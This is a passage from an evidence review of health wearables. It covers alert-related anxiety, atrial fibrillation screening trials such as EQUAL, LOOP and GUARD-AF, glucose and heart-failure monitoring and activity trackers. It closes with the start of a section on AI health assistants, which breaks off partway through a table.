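Trials in other groups don't settle whether monitors make people more anxious. Mensah Otabil and colleagues summarise a trial by Yen that compared a smartwatch or smart bracelet linked to an app with an app alone in adults aged 20 to 65. After three months, the people with wearables said they managed stress better and had a better quality of life. The trial is useful because it studied ordinary adults, but it measured lifestyle and quality of life instead of anxiety, and the participants knew which device they had. An older British trial of screening for atrial fibrillation found no difference in anxiety between people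 screened systematically and people checked when they happened to see a doctor. According to Tran and colleagues, that trial collected no anxiety scores from people who weren't screened.

### How people feel about an alert

Asking people directly how an alert made them feel can reveal reactions that a general questionnaire before and after a trial may miss. In the Michigan study, described earlier, Pastapur and colleagues interviewed 76 people who had reported an irregular-pulse alert. Thirty-two (42.1 percent) had some anxiety about it, mild in 26 and moderate in six. The average score on a modified GAD-7 was 4.3, just below the cutoff for mild anxiety.

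Most of the alerts behind the 42 percent figure came from a blood pressure monitor, so it isn't really a finding about watches. The researchers also had no anxiety scores from before the alerts, and many people are mildly anxious anyway. Among the Pulsewatch participants whom Naeem and colleagues studied, 31 percent had a GAD-7 score in the anxious range before they began wearing the watch. They were older and had survived strokes, so they aren't a proper comparison group, but their scores make 42 percent less striking.

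The people in the Michigan study had also contacted the researchers about their alert. People who weren't worried by an alert may never have called. If so, fewer than 42 percent of all the people who received alerts felt anxious.

Interviews suggest that a worrying result upsets people more than the monitoring does. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, Karregat, Vooijs and colleagues (2025) had 18 Dutch patients with palpitations wear a Withings watch for a week alongside a conventional Holter monitor. None minded the watch checking their pulse in the background, though it never sent any of them an irregular-pulse alert. When they took an ECG themselves, a normal result reassured them and an unreadable one made them feel insecure.

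Two of the 18 had an ECG that the software classified as a possible rhythm problem. One called an out-of-hours doctor. The other, a 71-year-old man, felt somewhat anxious but put it down to stress and followed the researchers' advice to seek help only if his symptoms called for it. An average of their reactions to the same message wouldn't describe either patient well.

### Worry about the heart

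The best-known evidence that wearables harm people with atrial fibrillation (AF) is *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (Rosman, Lampert and colleagues, 2024), a study from a clinic in North Carolina. It linked survey answers from 172 AF patients, whose average age was 73, to nine months of their medical records. Of these patients, 83 used a wearable. UNC School of Medicine announced that the study was the first to show that wearables "can significantly amplify anxiety" in people with AF.

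In a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, wearable users monitored their symptoms more, were more preoccupied with them, and had more concerns about their treatment than non-users. But the two groups had similar total scores on the Cardiac Anxiety Questionnaire, which asks about fear of heart symptoms, attention to the heart and avoidance of exertion, according to Healio's *In patients with AF, those with wearables use health care resources more* (2024).

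People who own a symptom monitor can be expected to monitor their symptoms more. TechTarget's *Wearables linked to ‘pathologic’ heart disease symptom monitoring* reports that about 45 percent of the users checked their heart rate or took an ECG every day. This could be a sign of fear or simply a habit, like weighing oneself.

One in five users, or about 17 people, felt intense anxiety in response to irregular-rhythm alerts, a finding that made headlines. Non-users had no device to alert them, so this finding can't show that users were more anxious overall. About 15 percent of users were anxious about alerts for a high or low heart rate. Most users said that their device helped them feel safe, and some of the 17 may have said so too, since a device can make people feel safer even if its alerts distress them.

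Some of these alerts must be especially frustrating for people who already know they have AF. In UNC Health's *Heart Condition?*, Rosman gives the example of a patient whose medication slows the heart at night. The watch correctly reports a low heart rate, but the alert doesn't help because the slowing is expected.

#### Symptom preoccupation

Preoccupation with symptoms is itself a problem. Liliequist and colleagues define symptom preoccupation in atrial fibrillation as fear of heart symptoms, constant attention to the heart, and behaviour meant to avoid or control the symptoms, such as repeatedly checking one's pulse or staying away from social events. They measured it with the Cardiac Anxiety Questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 72, using a cutoff of 26 or more.

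Of 409 Swedish patients with atrial fibrillation (AF) who answered an online survey, 37 percent scored above the anxiety cutoff, including 59 percent of the women and 23 percent of the men. Patients above the cutoff averaged 1.1 AF-related healthcare visits in three months, compared with 0.4 for the others, and had a clearly worse quality of life. Participants volunteered after seeing the study advertised, mostly in a newspaper, so the share among all AF patients could be higher or lower. The survey covered AF patients in general and did not measure how much wearables contributed to their anxiety.

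Only 12 of the 150 preoccupied patients also had clinically significant general anxiety on the GAD-7, the questionnaire that the Pulsewatch researchers used. So a person can be very afraid of heart symptoms and still score normally on it. The lack of change in GAD-7 scores after false alerts therefore doesn't rule out an increase in fear about the heart. Such an increase might fit with the decline in how healthy people felt.

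Some evidence suggests that breaking the cycle of fear and checking helps patients. Liliequist and colleagues cite research in which a form of cognitive behavioural therapy targeting symptom preoccupation improved the quality of life of patients with atrial fibrillation and reduced their use of healthcare. Preliminary results suggest that the therapy worked by reducing the preoccupation. This supports the idea that fear and checking do harm, but it doesn't show that a watch triggers them.

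### Do worried people buy more watches?

All comparisons between people with and without wearables are hard to interpret because people choose whether to wear one. A patient who fears a stroke has a good reason to buy a watch that detects AF. She would then appear in a survey as an anxious wearable user even if the watch had made her less anxious.

HCPLive's *Wearable heart rate tracking linked to increased anxiety in AFib patients* quotes Rosman and colleagues acknowledging that their data can't determine whether the monitoring or the distress came first. They write that fear may drive some patients to monitor themselves in an attempt to control their distress. Distress is common in AF with or without a device. According to the University of Wollongong, between 25 and 50 percent of people with AF have anxiety, depression or worry about symptoms.

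Rosman and colleagues used propensity matching to try to make the groups comparable. They estimated how likely each patient was to use a wearable, based on age, sex, type of AF, socioeconomic status, stroke risk and past treatment to control the heart's rhythm, and then compared users with non-users who were about equally likely to use one. They couldn't match on how anxious people had been before they got the device, because they surveyed patients only once.

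In *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use*, Wang, Nielsen and colleagues (2021) searched the medical notes of 16,320 atrial fibrillation patients in Utah for mentions of wearables and identified 348 users. Before the first mention of a device, users had averaged 7.2 medical visits, compared with 4.4 for non-users. The typical user had 13 phone calls on record, compared with one for the typical non-user. The users were also younger and healthier, so worse health doesn't explain the difference.

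This is weaker evidence than it looks that people who seek a lot of care are the ones who take up wearables. A patient who phones the clinic every month gives staff many more chances to write "Apple Watch" in the notes, so the search would tend to pick out frequent callers. Some patients had probably owned the device for a while before anyone mentioned it. Almost two-thirds of the non-users were at their first AF visit, compared with 11.5 percent of the users, so the non-users had had less time to build up a record.

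Anxiety probably leads some people to start monitoring their health, and monitoring probably makes some people more anxious. For example, a frightened patient might buy a watch whose readings can then frighten her more or, occasionally, reassure her. Researchers would have to measure anxiety before people get a device and randomly assign who gets one to separate the two effects.

### More care, for better or worse

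The differences in care are clearer than the differences in anxiety. Patient Care Online's *Individuals with Atrial Fibrillation Who Use Wearable Devices Report Heightened Symptom Monitoring* gives the averages from Rosman's study:

| Per patient over nine months | Wearable users | Non-users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AF-related visits, tests and procedures | 4.05 | 2.70 |
| Outpatient visits for AF | 2.04 | 1.33 |
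| Heart-rhythm tests and procedures | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| Messages to clinicians | 3.59 | 2.41 |

At about one extra message per patient, a clinic with 1,000 such patients would have to answer nearly 1,200 more messages in nine months, or about six every working day.

From a pool of 16,320 patients, Wang and colleagues compared 125 users with 500 matched non-users. Over 90 days, 17.6 percent of the users and 7.4 percent of the non-users had an ablation, a procedure that scars small areas of heart tissue to stop them from setting off AF. A combined score for healthcare use was only slightly higher among users (3.55 against 3.27), and the number of phone calls was about the same. Pulse rates, the study's measure of how well AF was controlled, were also about the same.

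Pulse rate is a poor way to judge an ablation, which aims to restore a normal rhythm and relieve symptoms. A patient's pulse can be 75 whether or not they are in AF, so the pulse results don't show that the users had twice as many procedures without benefit. Wang and colleagues chose pulse rate because clinics record it at nearly every visit.

We also don't know whether the watches led to the ablations. An ablation usually takes weeks to arrange, so some of those done within the 90 days were probably already under discussion when a doctor first recorded that the patient had a watch. Patients who were considering an ablation may also have bought a watch to see how often they were in AF.

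If wearables did lead to more treatment, some of it may have been good treatment. *Ethical Challenges With Smartwatch-Based Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* describes two ways a watch ECG can help people already diagnosed with AF. Some patients take a drug only when an episode starts (the "pill in the pocket" approach), and they can use a watch to check whether one has started. A watch can also show whether AF has come back after an ablation. One patient whom Rush and colleagues interviewed used a watch to confirm episodes, and took an increase in episodes as a cue to cut down on alcohol, caffeine and stress.

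But some of this care will have been useless or harmful. The woman with 916 ECGs made 12 visits without any change in her treatment, and an unnecessary ablation exposes a patient to the risks of an invasive procedure with no benefit. We can't tell useful care from wasted care by counting visits, because we would need to know what each visit led to and how the patients did afterwards.

People who attend heart clinics are also unusual in how much they involve their doctors. In a survey of 1,008 Americans by Ohio State University's medical center (Bay News 9, 2025), only one in four of those who monitored their heart with a device had shared the data with a doctor. The share was higher in the Rock Health survey, which asked about all kinds of health data. For many wearers the problem may be too little contact with a doctor, as it was for the people in the Omron study whose AF went undiagnosed.

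### Brief alarm and lasting anxiety

An average can hide harm to a few people. Suppose a watch raises the GAD-7 score of one wearer in 20 by five points, enough to take someone from no anxiety to mild anxiety, and doesn't affect the other 19. The average rises by a quarter of a point, which Pulsewatch would have had almost no chance of detecting. If the watch also reassures a few of the 19, the average might not rise at all.

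Monitors are most likely to harm people with AF who are already preoccupied with their symptoms and people with insomnia who are trying hard to fix it. There is evidence that worry and checking make things worse in both groups, and a monitor makes checking easy. Women with AF may also be at higher risk, since many more women than men in the Swedish survey were preoccupied with their symptoms. Low income is a less convincing risk factor, because low-income participants in Pulsewatch were already more anxious when the study began.

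How long the anxiety lasts also matters. A man who gets an irregular-pulse alert at 10 p.m. may lie awake all night, have a normal ECG later that week and hardly think about it again. That is unpleasant, but it isn't an anxiety disorder, and the GAD-7, which measures how often symptoms have bothered someone over two weeks, could easily miss it. The Michigan researchers did catch this kind of reaction, but they didn't question people again after the follow-up tests, so nobody knows how many of the 32 were still worried a month later. Tran and colleagues followed people for 14 days, and Robson and colleagues for only a week after the false score.

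How long people stay alarmed probably depends a good deal on how soon someone qualified looks at the recording. The patients in Karregat's study had to wait until after the week of monitoring for their results, and one disliked the thought of spending that week wondering whether it was something serious.

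## When does continuous monitoring improve health?

Continuous monitoring is most likely to improve health when it catches a problem that would otherwise do serious harm and that someone can treat in time. Glucose monitors for people who take insulin are the best example. The evidence is weaker for atrial fibrillation screening, because watches and patches find many more cases but most trials haven't shown that finding them prevents strokes.

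A monitor might lead to more diagnoses, change people's treatment, prevent bad events such as strokes and hospital stays, or improve quality of life. More diagnoses don't guarantee any of the others. Suppose a watch finds AF in a 74-year-old man who already takes an anticoagulant for a clot in his leg. The diagnosis doesn't change his treatment. His neighbour gets the same diagnosis and starts an anticoagulant. The drug makes her more likely to bleed, and if her chance of a stroke was only 1 percent a year, it most likely won't help her. Knowing they have AF may also make either of them sleep worse. EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, a commentary on smartwatch screening, therefore calls AF detection a surrogate outcome, meaning a measurement that stands in for something patients care about.

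### The EQUAL trial

The best evidence that a watch leads to more diagnoses comes from EQUAL, a Dutch trial reported in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 437 patients at two centres to six months with an Apple Watch or to usual care. The patients were at least 65, with a median age of 75, and none had known atrial fibrillation. All had a raised score on a standard stroke-risk scale, which adds points for age and for conditions such as hypertension.

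People in the watch group wore it for at least 12 hours a day. They recorded an ECG whenever they had symptoms or the watch reported an irregular pulse, and two trained cardiac nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, the nurses discussed suspicious recordings with a cardiologist, and the patient got a phone call if the cardiologist confirmed a problem. The patient's own cardiologist then decided on treatment.

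After six months, doctors had diagnosed AF in 21 of the 219 people with a watch (9.6 percent) and five of the 218 without one (2.3 percent). The difference is 7.3 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 11.7). *EQUAL*, a summary from the American College of Cardiology, reports this as one extra diagnosis for every 14 people screened. All five people diagnosed under usual care had symptoms, compared with nine of the 21 in the watch group. So 12 of the 16 extra diagnoses can be attributed to AF without symptoms, and the other four to symptoms that might otherwise have gone unexplained.

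Treatment changed too, since everyone diagnosed with AF started an anticoagulant. But EQUAL was far too small to test whether this prevented strokes. At a stroke rate of 1 percent a year, 437 people would have about two strokes in six months, so the trial could hardly have shown a benefit even if the watch prevented every stroke. The watch group had one stroke and one death from heart disease, and the usual-care group had two heart attacks. Fewer people with a watch went to an emergency department (5.9 percent, against 8.3 percent with usual care), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

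The planned outcomes listed in MedPath's *Detection and Quantification of Atrial Fibrillation in High-risk Patients Using a Smartwatch*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, include medication, emergency visits and other rhythm problems, but not anxiety or quality of life. Seventeen people had a watch ECG that was first labelled as AF and then not confirmed, and it would be useful to know how they felt while they waited.

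The researchers also enlarged the trial partway through. In October 2023 they raised the target from 306 people to 436, because cardiologists were ordering more heart-rhythm tests for the usual-care patients than expected and finding more AF. (The original target comes from ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of an earlier registry entry.) Changing the size of an unblinded trial while it is running is a weakness, since researchers who can see how it is going could continue until the result looks good. This probably matters little here, because the effect is large and the final rates are close to the 10.2 and 1.7 percent the team predicted at the start.

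That prediction assumed that an implanted recorder would find AF in 20.4 percent of such patients within six months and that a watch worn for half the day would find it in half as many. The trial's senior investigator told TCTMD that the watch had detected about as much AF as implants had in earlier studies, which is generous given the trial's planning figures. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) reports a trial of two smartwatches in people who had recently had a stroke, in which detection depended largely on how long the AF lasted and how long people wore the watch.

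### Benefits and burdens per 1,000 people

The EQUAL trial's rates suggest that if 1,000 similar people wore a watch for six months, 96 would be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation (AF), compared with 23 under usual care. That is 73 extra diagnoses, with a margin of error from 29 to 117. Another 78 people (17 out of 219, scaled up) would get an unconfirmed AF label.

We can estimate how the extra diagnoses affect health using ARTESIA, a trial that compared the anticoagulant apixaban with aspirin in people with an average age of 77 whose pacemakers or defibrillators had recorded AF lasting between six minutes and 24 hours. ACC's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) reports that apixaban lowered the rate of strokes and other clots from 1.24 to 0.78 percent a year, but raised the rate of major bleeding from 0.94 to 1.71 percent a year. The last two rows below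 apply those differences to the 73 extra people.

| Per 1,000 people wearing a watch for six months | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Extra AF diagnoses | 73 |
| People with an AF label that nobody confirmed | 78 |
| ECGs for nurses to review | About 21,000 |
| Strokes prevented per year of treating the 73 | About 0.3 |
| Major bleeds caused per year of treating the 73 | About 0.6 |

Over ten years, the drug would prevent roughly three strokes and cause roughly six major bleeds, if these rates stay the same and everyone keeps taking it. A stroke often does more lasting damage than a bleed, so some patients would accept that trade-off and others wouldn't.

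The table's figure for strokes prevented could be too low. A watch that checks the pulse only occasionally is more likely to detect long episodes than short ones, so AF found by a watch may be more dangerous than the brief episodes in ARTESIA. Suppose AF found by a watch carries a stroke risk of 3 percent a year without treatment, and an anticoagulant prevents two-thirds of those strokes. Treating the 73 people would then prevent about 1.5 strokes a year, five times the number in the table and more than the number of major bleeds. The case for screening depends heavily on which estimate is more accurate, and EQUAL can't show which one is.

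The bleeding figure could also be too low. Aspirin causes some bleeding, so comparing apixaban with no drug would probably show a bigger increase. The table also counts only major bleeds. In CHAMPION-AF, a trial that compared anticoagulants with a heart implant, 19 percent of the people on anticoagulants had a major or other medically important bleed within three years, even though the researchers had chosen people at low risk of bleeding (ACC, 2026). At that rate, about 14 of 73 people would have such a bleed. Some of them would have bled without the drug, but the trial had no untreated group to show how many.

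The figure of 21,000 ECGs is rough because the table assumes that the average EQUAL participant sent in about as many as the typical one, who sent in 21. If so, nurses would read well over 100 ECGs a day, and nearly 290 for each extra diagnosis. This work kept the 78 people with an unconfirmed label from waiting much more than a day for an answer. In the Omron study, nobody passed on the cardiologists' conclusions, so people in the same position could wait indefinitely.

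### Larger screening trials

Trials large enough to count strokes have used other kinds of monitor. In LOOP, people aged 70 to 90 with stroke risk factors had a recorder implanted under the skin and were followed for a median of 5.4 years. In GUARD-AF, Americans aged 70 and over wore an ECG patch for 14 days. The trial enrolled 11,905 people from 149 primary care sites, according to the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). The results below come from ACC's 2025 review, with EQUAL added for comparison.

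| Screened group compared with usual care | LOOP (implant) | GUARD-AF (patch) | EQUAL (watch) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AF diagnosed | 31.8% v 12.2% | 5.0% v 3.3% | 9.6% v 2.3% |
| Started an anticoagulant | 29% v 13% | 4.2% v 2.8% | All those diagnosed |
| Stroke (LOOP also counted other clots) | 4.5% v 5.6% | 0.7% v 0.6% | 1 person v 0 |

In both of the larger trials, screening led to more diagnoses and more treatment but no clear reduction in strokes. Major bleeding was about equally common in the screened and unscreened groups. These results don't show that treating this kind of AF is ineffective.

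GUARD-AF had about 5,950 people in each group. Screening led an extra 1.4 percent of the screened group, about 83 people, to start an anticoagulant. At ARTESIA's rates, treating 83 people for a year prevents 0.4 strokes, in a group where about 40 people were hospitalized for stroke. No trial of that size could detect such a small difference. GUARD-AF also ended early. ACC attributes this to the Covid pandemic, while an editorial quoted by ACC (2024) says the funder asked for it.

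LOOP had a better chance of finding an effect, because the implant led 16 more people in every 100 to start an anticoagulant. If all 16 had taken it for the full 5.4 years, we would expect about 0.4 fewer strokes per 100 people, based on the rates in ARTESIA. The actual difference was 1.1 fewer per 100, but it could be due to chance, so the result is compatible with either a useful reduction in strokes or no reduction.

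The most favourable result comes from STROKESTOP, which invited Swedes aged 75 and 76 to take brief ECGs with a handheld device. The invited group had slightly fewer bad events, on a combined measure that included stroke and death from any cause. The programme prevented one such event for every 91 people invited. That number includes people who never took part, so the benefit to participants may be greater. But a combined measure can improve without a clear fall in strokes, and when ESC announced the GUARD-AF results, it wrote that no trial had yet established that AF screening lowers stroke rates.

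The AMALFI trial doesn't change this conclusion much. Its researchers searched the electronic records of 27 British primary care practices for older people at moderate to high risk of stroke, and mailed ECG patches to half of the 5,040 people they enrolled. ACC's *AMALFI* (2025) describes the gains in long-term diagnosis and use of anticoagulants as modest. A low-risk population can't explain this, because the participants were 78 on average and nearly one in five had already had a stroke or mini-stroke.

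### Overdiagnosis

Screening finds some AF that would never have caused symptoms or harm. Correctly diagnosing such a condition is called overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed patient has AF and takes a drug for it every day without benefit. Overdiagnosis is different from a false alert. The 17 people in EQUAL whose AF label went unconfirmed were not overdiagnosed, because nobody diagnosed them with AF.

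Researchers cannot tell whether a particular patient was overdiagnosed. If she takes an anticoagulant and never has a stroke, the drug may have prevented one, or she may never have had one even without it. Researchers can only estimate overdiagnosis by comparing screened and unscreened groups. If screening only found AF earlier, the number of diagnoses in the unscreened group should slowly catch up as symptoms appeared.

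In LOOP, diagnoses in the comparison group didn't catch up with those in the implant group. After more than five years, doctors had diagnosed AF in 31.8 percent of the people with implants and 12.2 percent of the others, so about six in ten diagnoses in the implant group had no counterpart in the comparison group. That is probably too high an estimate of overdiagnosis, because some of the missing cases would have come to light later, and some people with undiagnosed AF may have had a stroke that nobody connected with it. The 12 people with silent AF in EQUAL were not all overdiagnosed either, since AF can cause a stroke without causing palpitations.

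Doctors could limit the harm of overdiagnosis if they could tell dangerous AF from harmless AF, but the time a person spends in AF may not be a good guide to whom to treat. Heart Rhythm's *AI-Driven Analysis Finds Atrial Fibrillation Burden Not Tied to Stroke Risk* (2026) reports an analysis of NOAH-AFNET 6, a trial in people whose AF was also found by an implanted device. Patients who spent more time in AF had no higher risk of stroke than those who spent less. The analysis covered people with pacemakers, so the result may not hold for AF that lasts long enough for a watch to catch. If it does hold, it weakens both the argument that watches find the more dangerous cases and the hopeful estimate of 1.5 strokes prevented a year.

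### Heartline

Heartline is the largest test of whether giving older people a smartwatch improves their health. Gibson, Steinhubl and colleagues (2023) describe its design in *Does early detection of atrial fibrillation reduce the risk of thromboembolic events?* Americans aged 65 and over who owned an iPhone but had never used a smartwatch joined through an app. Three-quarters of them, chosen at random, got an Apple Watch and the app's heart-health programme, and the rest got the programme alone. People who already had atrial fibrillation (AF) and took an anticoagulant formed a separate group, randomised in the same way. If the watch detects possible AF, the app tells the wearer to seek medical care.

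*The Heartline Experience* (2025) reports that 32,299 of the 34,244 people who enrolled started the programme. After two years, 86 percent were still using the app at least once a week. The app rewarded them with points, so ordinary watch owners probably lose interest sooner. Participants needed Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and its claims records let researchers follow diagnoses without clinic visits (Hills, Korjian and colleagues, 2026).

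Those papers cover the trial's design, recruitment and engagement, but not its main results, which TCTMD expected at the American College of Cardiology's meeting in March 2026. The design limits what any result can show, because Heartline's primary outcome is the time until a doctor diagnoses AF, which EQUAL has already shown a watch can change. Strokes are part of a secondary outcome that combines six kinds of event, and the researchers also planned to count hospital stays for bleeding.

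Even 34,244 people may be too few to show an effect on strokes. Suppose 20,000 of those given a watch had no known AF, and the watch led an extra two in 100 to start an anticoagulant. At ARTESIA's rates, treating those 400 people would prevent about two strokes a year. If the stroke rate were 0.5 percent a year, the watch would reduce the group's strokes from about 100 a year to 98, a difference too small to detect. A finding of "no difference in strokes" would therefore be little evidence either way about whether the watch works. Another goal of the newer trial of blood pressure monitors with AF detection is to shorten the time to diagnosis, according to UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026).

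### Watching for AF after treatment

A smartwatch might be more useful to people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation (AF). AF often comes back after an ablation, and patients have trouble telling a recurrence from ordinary palpitations. In *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 168 patients at a London hospital to an Apple Watch or to standard follow-up with clinic visits at 3, 6 and 12 months. The watch group recorded an ECG every day and whenever they had symptoms.

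ACC's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) describes a trial that measured all four kinds of outcome, and the groups differed clearly on only two. The watch group had more recurrences detected, by a ratio of 1.83, and the median time to first detection was 116 days instead of 132. It also had fewer than half as many unplanned hospital stays (a ratio of 0.46, with a margin of error from 0.25 to 0.82). But about the same share of each group was taking drugs to control heart rhythm at 12 months, and quality of life was similar, at 78 and 76 on a scale from 0 to 100.

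It isn't obvious how a watch could keep people out of hospital without changing their drugs or how well they felt, but it may have reassured them. A patient with a pounding heart can record an ECG, see a normal rhythm and stay at home. Holter monitor use fits this explanation. Doctors ordered about half as many for the watch group, and in the standard group 19 of the 28 patients who wore one had no rhythm problem while wearing it. But everyone knew which group they were in, which may have affected decisions about admission. With 168 patients, a few who were often in hospital could also have had a large influence on the result.

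The result conflicts with Rosman's clinic survey, in which AF patients with wearables used more care than those without. The London trial is better evidence of cause because it randomized who got the watch. It also tested more than a shop-bought watch, since patients had guidance on recording ECGs and could send them to a team for review.

The typical patient recorded 170 ECGs in a year and sent in only 1.9 percent of them. Ahluwalia and colleagues call the workload for staff modest, which it would not have been if every recording had gone to a nurse, as in EQUAL. Leaving the choice to patients worked partly because symptoms were a good guide to AF in this trial. The odds of AF were 16 times as high on ECGs that patients had marked with a symptom. Symptoms wouldn't help in screening, where the aim is to find AF that people can't feel. The trial also excluded 192 of the 449 patients assessed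 because they had no iPhone.

### Glucose monitors

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to work out doses several times a day, and too large a dose can make them pass out. A continuous glucose monitor gives them a reading when they need one. In the DIAMOND trial, which Roy Beck and colleagues published in 2017, 158 American adults who injected insulin used either a continuous monitor or finger-prick tests. After 24 weeks, HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, had fallen by 1.0 percentage point with the monitor and 0.4 without it. People with the monitor spent about 43 minutes a day with low blood sugar, compared with about 80 minutes for the others.

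HbA1c is also a surrogate outcome, but a much better one than AF detection, because earlier trials had shown that lowering it prevents damage to the eyes and kidneys. The WISDM trial (2020) also recorded a direct harm, severe low blood sugar. Among 203 people aged 60 and over with type 1 diabetes, the group with continuous monitors had one episode and the group using finger pricks had ten.

In DIAMOND, the monitor had a smaller and more specific effect on quality of life. People who used it became more confident about avoiding low blood sugar and less distressed about their diabetes, but their general wellbeing didn't clearly improve. So people can feel less burdened by their illness even if the monitor's alarms wake them at night.

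Type 2 diabetes is more varied. The MOBILE trial (2021) studied 175 adults who took long-acting insulin but no mealtime insulin. Over eight months, HbA1c fell from 9.1 to 8.0 percent with a continuous monitor and from 9.0 to 8.4 percent with finger pricks. The gain was worthwhile, though a little smaller than DIAMOND's. These patients couldn't correct a high reading after lunch with an extra dose, so much of the benefit probably came from what they learned about food and from changes their doctors made later. Someone who controls type 2 diabetes with diet alone can do even less about any one reading.

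People without diabetes have no dose to adjust, so glucose monitoring would have to improve their health through a lasting change in diet or weight, and a trial would need to measure that change. Viral Shah and colleagues (2019) put sensors on 153 healthy people and found that they typically spent about half an hour a day above 140 milligrams per decilitre, a level healthy people often pass after a meal. A consumer who sees her glucose jump after a bowl of rice may well be looking at a normal reading. She might respond by eating better or by giving up rice for no reason.

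### Heart failure and hospital wards

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body. A patient may gain two kilograms of water in the days before she has trouble breathing, which should give doctors time to raise her dose of a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid. Patients in the heart failure trials had to step on a scale or put on a blood pressure cuff each day, so the monitoring wasn't quite continuous. But somebody else watched the readings and had to respond, which makes the trials a good test of what the response adds.

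Two trials of remote monitoring for heart failure had different results. BEAT-HF (2016) followed 1,437 patients leaving hospitals in California. Half of them sent in their weight, blood pressure, heart rate and symptoms each day, and nurses phoned when the readings looked bad. Within six months, 50.8 percent of the monitored patients and 49.2 percent of the others had been readmitted. In TIM-HF2 (2018), which enrolled 1,571 patients in Germany, monitored patients lost 4.9 percent of their days to death or unplanned heart-related hospital stays, compared with 6.6 percent under usual care. The monitored patients also died at a lower rate (about 8 deaths per 100 patients a year, compared with 11).

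One likely reason is that the TIM-HF2 staff had more power to act. Doctors and nurses staffed a monitoring centre day and night and worked closely with the patients' own doctors, whereas the BEAT-HF nurses mostly had to ask patients to contact their doctor. Many BEAT-HF patients also failed to send readings regularly. The patients differed too, since TIM-HF2 excluded people with major depression, who might have found daily monitoring harder to keep up. The contrast between the trials therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the response to readings matters.

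Hospital warning systems can save lives when staff use them. In the CONCERN trial, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems to use an AI early-warning system or continue usual care. Over about 60,900 hospital stays, patients on units with the system had a 36 percent lower risk of dying at any given time than patients on the other units. They were also 25 percent more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. These transfers may partly explain the lower risk of death, since patients who are getting worse often need intensive care.

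CONCERN analyzes how nurses keep their records, so it doesn't need any new sensors. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient checks his blood pressure more often, or writes a comment at 3 a.m., before his vital signs have changed much. The software detects that pattern and shows it to the whole team. Because the signal starts with a nurse who is already concerned, her colleagues may be more willing to act on it than on an alert from a chest patch that has given false alarms all night.

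Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, uses software in northern California to predict which ward patients will get worse. Specially trained nurses at a remote site review the alerts before contacting the hospital's rapid-response team. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues (2020) found that patients who reached the alert threshold were about 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days once the system was running. Hospitals adopted the system at different times and not at random, so other improvements may explain some of the reduction in deaths.

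### Activity trackers

Activity trackers make people somewhat more active. A 2022 review by Ty Ferguson and colleagues, which combined many earlier reviews, found a gain of about 1,800 steps a day. But more steps don't always lead to the result people want. In the IDEA trial (2016), 471 overweight young adults joined a weight-loss programme. After six months, half of them began using a wearable tracker, while the others recorded their activity on a website. At two years, the tracker group had lost an average of 3.5 kilograms and the others 5.9. The reason is unclear, but the tracker may have distracted people from what they ate, or they may have treated a day of many steps as permission to eat more.

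### Which conditions matter most

We can use these trials to check four conditions that might explain why monitoring succeeds or fails: a high risk of disease before monitoring starts, a finding that doctors can treat, quick confirmation of that finding, and someone responsible for responding.

High prior risk is the least reliable guide to whether monitoring will help. Alerts are more likely to be correct in high-risk people, and there is more harm for treatment to prevent. But LOOP, GUARD-AF and AMALFI all screened older people, and none of them clearly reduced strokes. Age also raises the risk of bleeding, so the people most likely to have AF can also be those most harmed by anticoagulants. ACC suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may be better candidates for screening than those over 75, which is plausible, but these trials weren't designed to test it.

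Whether the finding is treatable matters more, as long as we also consider how much the treatment helps. Atrial fibrillation (AF) found by a device is treatable, but at the rates in the ARTESIA trial, a doctor has to treat about 217 people for a year to prevent one stroke. Someone who takes insulin and sees her glucose falling can drink some juice and be out of danger in 15 minutes. The monitor can help her this way many times, whereas an AF screening programme usually has only one chance to help each patient.

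The contrast between EQUAL and the Omron study suggests that quick confirmation spares people some worry and delay. It's harder to say whether it prevents strokes, because none of these trials randomly varied how fast a doctor looked at the result. A few weeks' delay also matters less for a stroke risk of 1 percent a year than for low blood sugar or a failing heart.

Having someone responsible for responding seems close to essential, but that person also needs the means to act. The BEAT-HF nurses had the responsibility but too little power to change treatment. With a glucose monitor, the responsible person is usually the patient, who can treat low blood sugar with juice at home without anyone's permission. LOOP met all four conditions reasonably well but did not clearly reduce strokes, probably because so many of the people treated would never have had one.

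## What changes when an AI assistant interprets the data?

An AI health assistant adds an explanation to the numbers. The explanation can reassure someone whose reading is within her usual range, but it can also give her an unfounded reason to worry. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 found that AI often made mistakes when interpreting wearable data and advising people on when to see a doctor. There is much less evidence on whether an assistant makes people more or less anxious.

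### The assistants available in late 2026

OpenAI opened its assistant to US users in July 2026. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, presumably most of them without any wearable data. Google released its Health Coach worldwide in May for Fitbit and Pixel Watch owners, at $9.99 a month. Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March in *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) and now offers a preview to US subscribers. The table also draws on two help pages, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* and Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, and on Apple's announcement of a study app in November.

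| Assistant | What it can read | What it sends unasked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health in ChatGPT | Apple Health, Android's Health Connect, US medical records | Updates when new records arrive or the software detects a health trend |
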